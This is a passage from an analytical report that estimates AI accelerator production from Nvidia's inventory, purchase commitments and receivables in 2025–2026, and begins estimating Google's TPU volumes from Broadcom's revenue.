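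Later sales allow a rough test of these estimates. If a chip spends 9 to 12 weeks in process, the 1.19 million chips estimated with the 70% share imply an output of 1.3 million to 1.7 million a quarter. The 1.57 million in the first row, estimated with the 50% share, imply 1.7 million to 2.3 million. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was about $75 billion, equivalent to about 1.4 million GPUs at GB300 prices. The 70% share therefore fits better if the assumed costs are right. Higher costs would lower both estimates and could make the 50% share fit too.

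Nvidia's raw materials limit how many chips it can finish soon. Epoch AI describes the GPU-related part as primarily HBM, but its model counts only 30% to 70% of it as memory, with a median of 50%. If 75% of the $3.8 billion in raw materials is GPU-related and half of that is memory, Nvidia holds about $1.4 billion of memory. At $15 a gigabyte, that is enough for roughly 330,000 B300s with 288 gigabytes each. Adding these to the chips in process would double-count some of them, because some of the memory will go onto dies already in process.

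### H200s that stayed in stock

An inventory balance is a good guide to recent production only if the goods sell soon. Epoch AI assumes that finished goods and nearly complete chips ship within about a quarter, because demand for Nvidia's GPUs is so high.

This seems reasonable for Nvidia as a whole. Its cost of revenue was about $20.5 billion in the quarter to April 2026, so the finished goods it held in January equalled less than six weeks of the sales that followed.

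The 700,000 H200s don't fit the assumption. Epoch AI supposes that Nvidia completed 15% of them in the first quarter of 2025, 22% in the second, 45% in the third and 18% in the fourth. On that timeline, about 570,000 had been in stock for at least three months by the end of the year. The quarterly split is a guess, but because Nvidia was moving production to Blackwell, it is hard to construct a plausible split in which most of the H200s were only weeks old.

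Nvidia also wasn't selling Hopper chips fast enough to clear the stock. Its Hopper revenue in the quarter to October 2025 represents about 77,000 GPUs. At that rate, a stock of 700,000 would last nine quarters, even if Nvidia made no more.

Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell the H200s to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. Nvidia received a licence for some of these sales in February 2026 but had earned no revenue under it by the time of its annual report. It sold at most about 40,000 chips to China in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia could also have sold H200s elsewhere, so low sales to China don't prove that the rest stayed in its warehouses. If it still held all 700,000 at the end of July, they would have made up more than a third of its finished goods by cost.

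Epoch AI deals with the problem by assigning the H200s to the quarters in which it thinks Nvidia made them. It could do this only because Reuters reported the number. Nvidia's balance sheet doesn't break down inventory by product, so a slow-selling chip that the press hadn't reported on would look the same as a new one waiting for its first shipment.

### The H20 write-down

Nvidia's $4.5 billion H20 charge in early 2025 lowered the value recorded in its accounts but not the number of chips it held. Epoch AI estimates that $1.9 billion of the charge was for goods Nvidia already owned. It divides this by the H20's bill of materials to get 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each. The rest of the charge covered purchase obligations. Dividing the whole $4.5 billion by the same costs would give 1.4 million to 1.7 million chips, more than twice as many.

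The split agrees with Nvidia's own accounts. In the six months to July 2025, Nvidia recorded $3.2 billion of inventory provisions, which are charges for stock whose cost it may not recover. Of this, $886 million came in the second three months, leaving about $2.3 billion for the first three, when Nvidia took the H20 charge. Subtracting $1.9 billion for the H20 leaves $0.4 billion for all other products. This is close to the $378 million of provisions that Game Industry Library (2025) lists for the quarter to October 2025 in its summary of Nvidia's accounts.

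Epoch AI also notes that its chip count matches independent reports of 600,000 to 700,000 stranded H20s. This match is the best support for dividing inventory by a bill of materials, because it checks the result against a reported number of actual chips. But it tests the cost of only one Hopper-generation product and doesn't show what a Blackwell mounted on its board costs in Nvidia's accounts.

Provisions can also hide production from anyone who looks only at the change in inventory. Nvidia's total rose from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $11.3 billion in April, according to Game Industry Library and OpenCapital, a financial data site. That is an increase of about $1.2 billion. Without the $2.3 billion of provisions, it would have been about $3.6 billion. In dollars, the identity that connects production to sales needs another term:

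production = cost of the goods sold + change in inventory + write-downs

Nvidia includes write-downs in its reported cost of revenue, so the cost of goods sold used here must exclude them to avoid counting them twice.

A company can still sell chips it has written down. AMD took an $800 million charge on its MI308X, another chip for China, in the second quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, it reversed $360 million of that charge in the fourth quarter after it obtained licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI leaves those later sales out of its production estimate because it has already counted the chips in the written-down stock.

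Nvidia sold far fewer H20s under its licences than it wrote down. VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call puts H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter, and Nvidia later reported about $60 million in total sales under the licences. At $12,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the number in the write-down.

### When inventory rises

Inventory can grow because a company is preparing to sell more or because it can't sell what it has made. OpenCapital's guide to the measure lists slowing demand and overproduction as possible reasons for inventory to grow faster than sales. The dollar value of Nvidia's inventory grew by 60% in the nine months to July 2026, which might look worrying on its own.

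Comparing inventory with sales gives a better indication. Days of inventory measure how long the stock would last at the quarter's rate of sales:

days of inventory = inventory ÷ cost of revenue × days in the quarter

| Quarter ending | Inventory | Cost of revenue | Days of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $19.8 billion | $15.2 billion | 119 |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 114 |
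| April 2026 | $25.8 billion | $20.5 billion | 115 |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $24.1 billion | 119 |

The costs in the last three rows are calculated from the revenue and gross margins in Nvidia's earnings releases of February, May and August 2026. Inventory kept pace with sales throughout, as it would in a steady expansion. The measure would also stay flat if a surplus of one product replaced a shortage of another, so the kind of goods in stock matters too.

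Nvidia's filing for July 2026 divides the balance as follows:

| Category | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | +198% |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | +52% |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | −22% |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | +48% |

Finished goods fell from 47 days of sales to 26, while stocks of materials and half-built chips grew. A company struggling to sell its products would normally show the reverse. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of the July inventory balance, up from 42% a year earlier. She interprets the change as Nvidia committing to scarce memory well ahead of the Vera Rubin launch.

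Provisions support the same conclusion. They were $784 million in the quarter to July 2026, or 0.8% of revenue, compared with 1.9% in the same quarter of 2025. Nvidia also said on its August earnings call that its sales forecast was limited by supply, according to Statementdog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. This is weaker evidence because few executives would volunteer that demand was falling.

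AMD's accounts are harder to interpret. Its finished goods doubled during 2025, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, while work in process rose by only 11%. AMD attributed the inventory increase mainly to expanding its data-center products. But demand for one of its GPUs, the MI325X, had been disappointing, and AMD's revenue from data-center AI products fell in early 2026 as finished goods rose further, to $2.5 billion. Epoch AI therefore doesn't assume, as it does for Nvidia, that AMD's finished GPUs sell within a quarter. It counts those still in stock in March 2026 in addition to the production it estimates from sales.

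A large stock of materials suggests that Nvidia expects to sell many chips, but that expectation can turn out wrong. Low finished-goods inventory doesn't rule out weak demand further along the supply chain, because server assemblers may be holding chips that Nvidia has already sold.

Later sales can show whether the expectation was right. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose 20% to $115.8 billion at a gross margin of 74.8%, so its cost of revenue was about $29.2 billion. The goods it sold that quarter therefore cost nearly as much as its entire July inventory. Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion of the revenue, so at least part of the July build-up went into a product that customers were buying.

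The rise in dollars still overstates the rise in chips that Nvidia could make. If memory still cost $15 a gigabyte, the earlier method would give enough memory in July's raw materials for nearly 1 million chips with 288 gigabytes each, three times as many as in January. But Hsiao reports that Nvidia was absorbing higher memory costs. If the price had risen by half, the same dollars would cover only about 650,000 chips. Dividing work in process and finished goods by Blackwell costs would also give too many chips if the Rubins among them cost more to make.

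## Nvidia's purchase commitments: what they say about future production

Nvidia's inventory covers only the chips it will finish and sell within months. To estimate later production, analysts look at its purchase commitments, which rose almost eightfold in a year.

| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue that quarter | Months of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 10 |
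| April 26, 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 17 |
| July 26, 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 35 |
| October 25, 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 40 |

The April and July totals come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the October 2026 total comes from Tom's Hardware. The last column shows how long the commitments would last if Nvidia's cost of goods sold stayed at that quarter's level.

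Nvidia's purchase commitments rose eightfold over the year, but its quarterly cost of revenue only about doubled, so the rise doesn't mean that Nvidia plans to make eight times as many chips a year. Much of the rise comes from ordering further ahead and from higher memory prices.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

The commitments are for current and future designs of data-center systems. Nvidia says they are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. They have typically also included wafer processing and advanced packaging at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026).

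In November 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates, the small boards that packaged chips sit on, and with SPIL for packaging. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) puts a separate packaging agreement with Amkor at nearly $3 billion.

Nvidia also has commitments that aren't for chip parts. In July these were $29 billion of cloud services, $25 billion of data-center leases, $25 billion of equity investments and $8 billion of capital spending. Together with supply commitments, they total $366 billion. For October, Hardwareluxx gives a combined total of $518 billion and Tom's Hardware gives $540 billion. Using these totals to measure chip supply would overstate October's $390 billion of supply commitments by 33% and 38% respectively.

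If Nvidia orders $10 billion of memory and pays $2 billion up front, it has a $2 billion prepayment on its balance sheet and $8 billion still to pay. Nvidia's July filing doesn't list supplier prepayments separately. The two balance-sheet lines that could contain them, prepaid expenses and other assets, totalled $19.2 billion, but $5 billion of that was shares in public companies. Prepayments to suppliers were therefore at most about $14 billion, or 5% of the supply commitments.

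Nvidia also records a liability for excess purchase obligations, which are orders beyond what it expects to need. This liability was $2.1 billion in July, less than 1% of the commitments. Orders that Nvidia still expects to use don't add to it, however large they are.

Nvidia's purchase commitments include both firm orders and agreements that let suppliers buy materials according to criteria Nvidia sets. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost it money. The filing doesn't separate firm commitments from adjustable ones, so an analyst can't tell how much of the total Nvidia could avoid if demand fell.

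### When the payments fall due

The schedule of payments is more useful than the total, because it separates next year's supply from supply for later years.

| Fiscal year | Due as of July 2026 | Due as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
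| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Almost all of the increase is for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Payments due that year rose by $116 billion in three months, while those for fiscal 2029 rose by only $4 billion. Nvidia still has more than a year to place orders for fiscal 2029, so these figures don't mean that it expects production to fall by half that year.

The July figure for the rest of fiscal 2027 covers two quarters, while the October figure covers only one. If Nvidia neither added to nor postponed its orders for that year, it fulfilled $23 billion of them between July and October. Its total commitments still rose by $111 billion, so on that assumption it made $134 billion of new ones.

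The $69 billion due in the final quarter is much more than Nvidia's expected cost of goods sold. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter at a gross margin of 71% to 72%, which puts the cost of revenue at about $37 billion. The other $32 billion could go into inventory, deposits or manufacturing capacity. If it all went into inventory, inventory would roughly double from its July level. Payments due in a period can therefore differ greatly from the cost of the chips sold in it.

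### Comparing commitments with the sales forecast

In August Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. We can compare the cost of those sales with the payments due that year:

1. Add the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 to the forecast for the fourth: $81.6 billion + $96.2 billion + $115.8 billion + $130 billion = about $424 billion.
2. Increase it by 70%: $720 billion.
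3. Take 28% as the cost, since Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73%: $202 billion.

That is almost exactly the $203 billion due. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%, which gives revenue of $741 billion. The cost is $208 billion at a 72% margin and $200 billion at 73%, so the payments due are still within 3% of the cost at either margin.

The July schedule makes the match less impressive. At that point Nvidia had committed only $87 billion for fiscal 2028, less than half the cost implied by its 70% growth forecast. Colette Kress still cited the supply commitments on the August call as a reason for confidence in Nvidia's growth. By October the commitments for that year had more than doubled, but the revenue forecast had risen by only 3% (1.75 ÷ 1.70). Nvidia was evidently willing to make nearly the same forecast with far less supply under contract.

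An earlier total would also have been a poor guide to sales. Nvidia had $50.3 billion of purchase commitments in October 2025, and its cost of revenue over the next four quarters was about $91 billion. Even if all those commitments had been due within that year, they would have covered only 55% of the cost. Nvidia now seems to secure more of its supply before the year begins, so the old ratio can't be used to predict the new one.

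The two sides of the comparison also cover different things:

- Cost of revenue includes tariffs, shipping, warranty provisions and the cost of products for gamers. The supply commitments are only for data-center systems.
- Some fiscal 2028 sales will use parts that Nvidia already owns when the year starts.
- Some parts that arrive in fiscal 2028 will go into chips that Nvidia sells the following year.

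A growing company usually buys more than it uses. If Nvidia added $30 billion to its inventory during fiscal 2028, it would need to buy about $238 billion of goods to reach the raised forecast at a 72% margin. But it could order more before the year ends, so a schedule that covers $203 billion doesn't rule out reaching the forecast.

Finally, the commitments and the forecast come from the same managers. If they expect to sell $741 billion of goods, they will order enough supplies to make them. The match is evidence that Nvidia's purchasing plans fit its sales plans, but not that customers will buy the products. A large mismatch would have been more informative. For example, commitments of only $50 billion shortly before the year began would have cast doubt on whether Nvidia could get enough parts.

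### Higher memory prices and longer contracts

Memory accounts for most of the recent increase. Nvidia attributed the July rise mainly to memory, and finanzen.at's *Nvidia Just Raised Its Supply Commitments to $390 Billion, Mostly for Memory* (2026) quotes the company attributing the October rise to "the multi-year procurement of memory supply". Tom's Hardware puts new memory commitments in the July quarter at $160 billion, but that is the entire increase in the total, including any part that was not for memory.

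On its August call, Nvidia described memory pricing as extreme and expected prices to rise further the following year. Paying more for the same memory increases a company's purchase commitments without increasing the number of chips it can make.

For example, if memory costs $15 a gigabyte, as Epoch AI assumes, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 cost about $4,320, or 55% of the chip's estimated $7,800 production cost. If the price of memory doubled and other costs stayed the same, the chip would cost about $12,120 to produce.

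| | Before | After memory prices double |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip | $7,800 | $12,120 |
| Chips covered by $10 billion | 1.28 million | 825,000 |
| Commitments needed for 1.28 million chips | $10 billion | $15.5 billion |

The same number of chips now requires 55% more in commitments. More generally, if *s* is memory's original share of the cost and its price is multiplied by *p*:

growth factor for chips = growth factor for commitments ÷ (1 + *s* × (*p* − 1))

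If *s* is 0.55 and *p* is 2, the divisor is 1.55, so doubled commitments would cover only 29% more chips. The effect is smaller if boards, processors and other parts make up a larger share of the total cost than in this example.

Nvidia's margins give a rough indication of how much memory prices have risen so far. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, as it absorbs higher costs. Its cost per dollar of revenue would therefore rise by about 13%, from 25.2 cents to about 28.5 cents. If memory made up half of that cost and nothing else changed, memory would have become about 26% more expensive in one quarter. This estimate is only indicative, because the launch of Vera Rubin also changes the mix of products. It also reflects memory in products sold that quarter, whereas the new commitments are for memory that Nvidia will receive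 later, possibly at higher prices.

Longer contracts also inflate the total. A buyer that needs $10 billion of memory a year has a $10 billion commitment under a one-year contract and a $30 billion commitment under a three-year contract. If the price also doubles, the commitment becomes $60 billion, six times the original, even though the buyer will receive the same amount of memory each year. The payment schedule shows how much is due in each year, which corrects for contract length but not for price.

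### A rough conversion into GPUs

Nvidia's plans for the Ohio data-center site can be used to convert its fiscal 2028 payments into an approximate number of GPUs. Nvidia estimates that one generation of its equipment there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including networking and other equipment. At a gross margin of 72%, Nvidia's cost per GPU would be $28,000 to $37,000, so the $203 billion of fiscal 2028 payments would cover about 5.4 million to 7.3 million GPUs.

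For comparison, Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was equivalent to about 1.4 million GPUs at GB300 prices, or 5.6 million a year. On these figures, the commitments could support anything from a slight decline in annual GPU production to growth of about 30%, even though Nvidia forecasts 75% more revenue in fiscal 2028 than in fiscal 2027. Later GPUs will do more operations per second, so computing power could grow much faster than the number of chips.

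The estimate has at least two weaknesses. The first part of the Ohio site won't open until fiscal 2029. Nvidia may be selling a more expensive generation by then, and using that generation's cost for fiscal 2028 would undercount the GPUs. The calculation also assumes that everything due in fiscal 2028 goes into systems Nvidia sells that year, but some of it could go into inventory or pay for capacity Nvidia will use later.

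Agreements that specify quantities avoid the price problem. Hardwareluxx reports that Kinsus plans to raise the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. This is better evidence of physical expansion than a dollar total, but it covers only one supplier, and some of the added capacity may go to larger chip packages, which need larger substrates, rather than to more chips. Nvidia said in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs over the eight quarters ending in the second quarter of fiscal 2029, an average of 1 million a year.

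### Evidence of supply or financial risk?

Tom's Hardware argued in August that the commitments were a strategic move to secure future shipments, not precautionary stockpiling. The main evidence is that Nvidia says it can't meet demand. Nvidia reported that customers' forecasts implied 100% growth in fiscal 2028, while it thought at the time that it could supply 70%. In a shortage, a company that reserves memory early can make more chips than one that waits.

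But customers' forecasts aren't orders. Nvidia's July filing lists only $3.2 billion of revenue still to come under contracts longer than one year, and $3 billion of that was already in deferred revenue. The figure excludes shorter contracts and the later Amazon agreement. Even so, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers beyond the next year were far larger than customers' commitments to Nvidia under these longer contracts.

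Nvidia warns in the filing that its demand estimates can be inaccurate and that customers may postpone purchases if they lack data centers or financing. The investor Tunguz (2026) counts the supply commitments in a $581 billion total that also includes power guarantees, leases and Nvidia's stakes in AI startups and cloud companies that buy its chips. That total is more useful for judging Nvidia's financial exposure than its chip production. The items in it also share a source of risk, because Nvidia helps to finance some of the customers whose demand is supposed to justify the supply commitments.

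Suppose fiscal 2028 revenue were $593 billion, 20% below the raised forecast. At a 72% margin, the goods sold would cost about $166 billion, leaving $37 billion of the $203 billion unused if Nvidia couldn't cancel or postpone any of it. Nvidia could use some of the parts the following year, so not all of this would become a loss. But the $2.1 billion liability for excess orders gives little indication of the effect of a future fall in demand.

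Nvidia's 2022 downturn shows that purchase commitments can be a poor forecast of sales. Nvidia had ordered heavily during the preceding chip shortage, but then demand for its gaming GPUs dropped and its revenue fell for two quarters in a row. It took charges for unsold stock and for supplies it had ordered but no longer needed. The comparison with 2026 is imperfect because gaming was a much larger share of Nvidia's business in 2022, but in both cases the orders followed a period when supply seemed too scarce.

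Nvidia can also lose money on purchase commitments while overall demand is strong. It recorded $3.1 billion of charges for excess purchase obligations in the first half of fiscal 2026, when new export rules restricted sales of the H20. It recorded another $501 million in the first half of fiscal 2027, when demand for the H200 in China had weakened. Total revenue nearly doubled between the two periods.

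A drop in demand would affect Nvidia's sales before it affected deliveries of parts. Nvidia might still have to accept memory it had ordered, but it could store that memory and package fewer accelerators. Raw materials would then build up while work in process stopped growing. Raw materials can also build up before a product launch, as they did ahead of Vera Rubin, although work in process was growing then too. The liability for excess orders is also a useful indicator. It fell from $2.7 billion to $2.1 billion in the six months to July 2026. Nvidia added $501 million to it over that period, so the company must have settled or released about $1.1 billion of older obligations.

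## Nvidia's receivables: what unpaid invoices reveal about deliveries

Nvidia's receivables are for products it has already sold, unlike its purchase commitments, which are for chips it may make in the future. A receivable shows that Nvidia delivered something to a direct customer, recorded the revenue and is still waiting for the money. It doesn't show whether the chip is in a data center and has power, or which company will use it.

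Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July 2026. If the unpaid invoices had the same product mix as Nvidia's revenue, with compute at 84% of data-center sales, about $49 billion was for compute products. That is equivalent to about 1.1 million GB300s at $43,000 each. A count based on revenue already includes these chips, so adding them would count them twice.

The 1.1 million figure also doesn't measure how many chips are awaiting installation, because a cloud company can run a GPU for weeks before paying for it, or pay for one that is still in a warehouse. Some sales never create a receivable, because the customer pays in advance. Such prepayments accounted for $13.0 billion of the $177.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia recorded in the first half of fiscal 2027.

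### Days sales outstanding

Receivables grow with sales, so analysts usually convert them into days sales outstanding (DSO):

DSO = receivables ÷ revenue × days in the quarter

| Quarter ending | Receivables | Revenue | DSO | Approximate cash collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $33.4 billion | $57.0 billion | 53 | $51 billion |
| January 2026 | $38.5 billion | $68.1 billion | 51 | $63 billion |
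| April 2026 | $40.7 billion | $81.6 billion | 45 | $79 billion |
| July 2026 | $63.1 billion | $96.2 billion | 60 | $74 billion |
| October 2026 | about $81 billion | $115.8 billion | 64 | $98 billion |

Nvidia itself reported 53 days for October 2025, down from 54 in July. The last column is revenue minus the increase in receivables. This approximates what customers paid during the quarter but ignores changes in advance payments.

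The big change came in the quarter to July 2026, when revenue rose 18% but customers paid about 7% less than in the previous quarter. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, drew attention to the jump in receivables, though two of his comparisons exaggerate it. He put DSO between 43 and 46 days for the preceding eight quarters, but Nvidia's figures for 2025 include 54 and 53. He also compared a 64% rise in receivables over the six months from January with an 18% rise in revenue over one quarter. Quarterly revenue rose 41% over those six months, and receivables rose 55% from April to July.

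The next DSO calculation should use 98 days instead of 91 because the quarter to January 2027 is a week longer. If receivables reached $90 billion on Nvidia's forecast revenue of $130 billion, DSO would be 68 days. Using 91 days would give 63 and make a rise look like a fall.

### Who owes the money

A few customers account for most of Nvidia's receivables. According to Game Industry Library, four direct customers accounted for 22%, 17%, 14% and 12% of receivables in October 2025, or 65% in total. In January 2026, three accounted for 25%, 18% and 13%. By July, five accounted for 22%, 14%, 13%, 11% and 10%.

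*Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (2026), an article by the Swedish business news site Realtid, calculates that the debt concentrated among Nvidia's largest customers grew from about $21.5 billion in January to $44.1 billion in July, but the January figure covers three customers and the July figure covers five. The three largest owed $30.9 billion in July, 44% more than in January, while their share of total receivables fell from 56% to 49%.

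Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, so the companies that owe it money may not be the ones that will use the chips. Even cloud companies and AI model makers, which can buy directly, sometimes buy through these intermediaries. Nvidia's filing doesn't name its four largest debtors in October 2025, so readers can't tell how many were intermediaries.

The location of customers' headquarters partly shows how much Nvidia sells through intermediaries. Many server makers are based in Taiwan, and customers headquartered there provided $27.0 billion, or 28%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from products for end customers in the United States and Europe. Intermediaries' share of sales could be higher than 28%, because some server makers, such as Dell, are based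 in the United States.

Sales to Taiwanese customers more than doubled from $12.0 billion in the previous quarter, while sales to American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Taiwanese customers therefore accounted for all of Nvidia's revenue growth that quarter. If most of them were assemblers, more of the chips counted as delivered in July had yet to be built into servers than a quarter earlier.

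### What could have raised DSO

**Late sales.** DSO compares the money owed on the last day of a quarter with sales over the whole quarter, so it rises if deliveries bunch towards the end. If every customer pays after 45 days, receivables equal the sales of the last 45 days. For late sales alone to produce July's $63.1 billion in receivables, Nvidia would have had to make 66% of its sales in the second half of the quarter, at $1.4 billion a day, up from $0.7 billion in the first half. At that rate, revenue in the following quarter would have been about $128 billion, but it was $115.8 billion. Timing alone therefore probably doesn't explain July's receivables.

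It could explain the smaller rise in October. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August and recorded nearly $20 billion in revenue from it by the end of the quarter. If customers owed the same share of their other purchases as in July, those purchases accounted for about $63 billion of the receivables. The remaining $18 billion would be for Rubin systems, which would mean customers had yet to pay for nine-tenths of them.

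Sales late in a quarter don't change the total number of chips, but they change when an analyst should count them. Epoch AI spreads revenue evenly over each fiscal quarter. If sales in the quarter to July had bunched as in the example, this method would count about $9 billion of revenue in April to June that belongs in July to September. Chips sold in the last few weeks of a quarter are also less likely to be running by the end of it.

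Tunguz quotes Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, attributing the July rise to **longer payment terms** for some investment-grade customers with large agreements spanning several quarters. To account for the rise, sales on these terms would have needed to reach $30 billion, or 31% of revenue, assuming those customers had paid nothing by the end of the quarter and everyone else paid at April's average speed.

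The list of large debtors supports her account. Companies must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, and Nvidia listed only one direct customer for that quarter, at 16%. The largest debtor owed 22% of receivables, or $13.9 billion, and provided at most 16% of revenue, or $15.4 billion, so its DSO was at least 82 days. Customers outside the top five owed 30% of receivables but must have provided at least 44% of revenue, so their DSO was at most 41 days. A few large buyers accounted for the slow payment, as Nvidia's explanation implies, though a large order delivered late in the quarter would have a similar effect.

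Longer payment terms don't directly affect a chip count, because Nvidia records the sale at delivery regardless of when the customer pays. But they may widen the gap between delivered and installed chips, because a customer that doesn't have to pay for months has less reason to delay delivery until its data center is ready.

Under Tunguz's test, if DSO held or fell after July, that would indicate a one-time reset, and if it climbed, that would indicate Nvidia was extending more credit. It climbed to 64 days, but a single change in terms can also keep DSO rising for a year, even if deliveries are constant. A customer that buys $5 billion of chips every quarter on one-year terms owes $5 billion after the first quarter, $10 billion after the second and $20 billion after the fourth, when its debt levels off.

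Customers may also pay late because they are short of money. Nvidia warns that AI cloud companies and model makers have trouble raising money. Data-center customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies provided 44% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. But that share was 45% in July, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), so DSO rose in October without a shift towards these buyers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a server maker that owes Nvidia money may be waiting for payment from a struggling AI cloud company.

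If a buyer defaulted, Nvidia would lose money but the chips would still exist. An analyst shouldn't subtract them from the delivered stock unless Nvidia took them back. If the buyer resold the chips, Nvidia's revenue wouldn't increase, so a count based on revenue would still include each chip once. The default would matter more for forecasts of later sales.

**Supplier financing.** A long payment term is a loan from Nvidia to its customer, and it raises DSO. Nvidia also supports customers in ways that DSO doesn't pick up:

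- It owned $109.7 billion of shares and other investments in companies in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Realtid lists OpenAI, xAI and the AI cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius among the customers it has invested in.
- Under agreements worth $36 billion in July, AI clouds buy Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to rent capacity from them. Its commitment shrinks as other customers use that capacity.
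- Its guarantees could cost up to $118 billion if partners defaulted. Most of that is for the Ohio site that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by November 2026, ABC Color reports.

Some of this support can lower DSO. If Nvidia invests $3 billion in an AI cloud that spends the money on Nvidia GPUs and pays at once, Nvidia's revenue rises by $3 billion and its receivables don't rise. A company can also reduce its receivables by selling them to a bank, which is called factoring. Hudson Labs' *Key Changes and Red Flags* (2026), an automated comparison of Nvidia's filings, found no mention of factoring in the July filing.

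The GPUs in the $3 billion example are real, about 70,000 at $43,000 each, and belong in the delivered stock. But the sale is weaker evidence of demand than one to a customer spending its own money, so extrapolating from it could overstate future production. Financing can also distort the count by changing the price. If the AI cloud agreed to pay 10% more per GPU in return for the investment, the $3 billion would buy only about 63,000 GPUs, and an analyst using the usual price would count 10% too many.

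### The dispute of late 2025

Michael Burry, an investor who had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, called its dealings with customers circular. Realtid reports that he also accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied in a seven-page memo, rejecting comparisons with past accounting frauds and arguing that its customers pay within 53 days. That figure matches its days sales outstanding (DSO) for October 2025, but DSO is an average, so some customers may pay much more slowly.

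The October 2025 accounts contained other figures that could suggest unsold chips. Inventory had grown 32% in a quarter, while revenue grew 22%. Nvidia also generated $23.8 billion of cash from operations, below its net income of $31.9 billion. But VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call includes the claim that cloud companies were sold out and that customers were fully using their installed GPUs.

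Rapid growth can explain both figures, because inventory also rises when a company prepares for higher sales. The cash shortfall was $8.2 billion, less than the combined increase of about $10.5 billion in inventory and receivables. These increases would also appear if customers had stopped buying, so the October accounts alone couldn't settle the argument.

Later quarters give a better test. In the three months to January 2026, customers paid Nvidia about $63 billion, nearly twice what they had owed in October. Days sales outstanding (DSO) fell to 51 days and then to 45. Over the six months to April, Nvidia sold goods that had cost it $37.5 billion, compared with an inventory of $19.8 billion in October. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large build-up of unsold chips or invoices that customers would never pay.

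Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 that were slow to sell, but they had added nothing to its revenue or receivables. Prompt payment doesn't show that a buyer has switched a chip on, so some delivered chips may still have been idle at assemblers or data centers.

Prompt payment doesn't disprove Burry's other charges either. A customer can pay on time with money that Nvidia has invested in it. According to Realtid, the Financial Times's Lex column disagreed that the arrangement was circular, but even a circular sale can deliver real chips. Burry also charges that cloud companies assume too long a life for their chips when they calculate depreciation. If he is right, owners will retire chips sooner than those companies assume, and totals that ignore retirements will overstate the number of working chips.

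By October 2026, days sales outstanding (DSO) was 11 days above the figure Nvidia had used in its defence. Long payment terms may explain the difference, but even invoices with one-year terms from the quarter to July 2026 will be due by July 2027. If Nvidia makes large write-offs after that, or DSO rises further without another extension of terms or a surge in sales late in the quarter, that would be much stronger evidence that customers had taken more chips than they could pay for.

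## Google's and Amazon's own chips: estimates from a supplier and from a disclosure

Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design rather than sold them, so researchers can't start from the designer's revenue, as they do for Nvidia. For Google's TPUs, they use the revenue of the supplier, Broadcom. For Amazon's Trainium2, the best evidence is one sentence in an earnings release, which showed that an earlier estimate was far too high.

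### Google's spending, derived from Broadcom's revenue

Google sets the overall design of each TPU, and Broadcom does the detailed physical design. Epoch AI works back from Broadcom's revenue:

TPUs sold = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share of that ÷ average price per TPU

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, and its executives often say how much of it comes from custom accelerators, which they call XPUs. The rest comes from networking chips. Google's share of the accelerator revenue and the average price per accelerator are estimates.

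For Broadcom's fiscal 2024 the calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with AI chip revenue of $12.2 billion.
2. Keep the 65% to 70% that came from XPUs: about $8 billion to $8.5 billion.
3. Subtract the $987 million that Meta, the other main XPU customer, spent with Broadcom. This leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Some of that money may have gone on networking chips. If only half of it paid for XPUs, Google spent about $500 million more than calculated.

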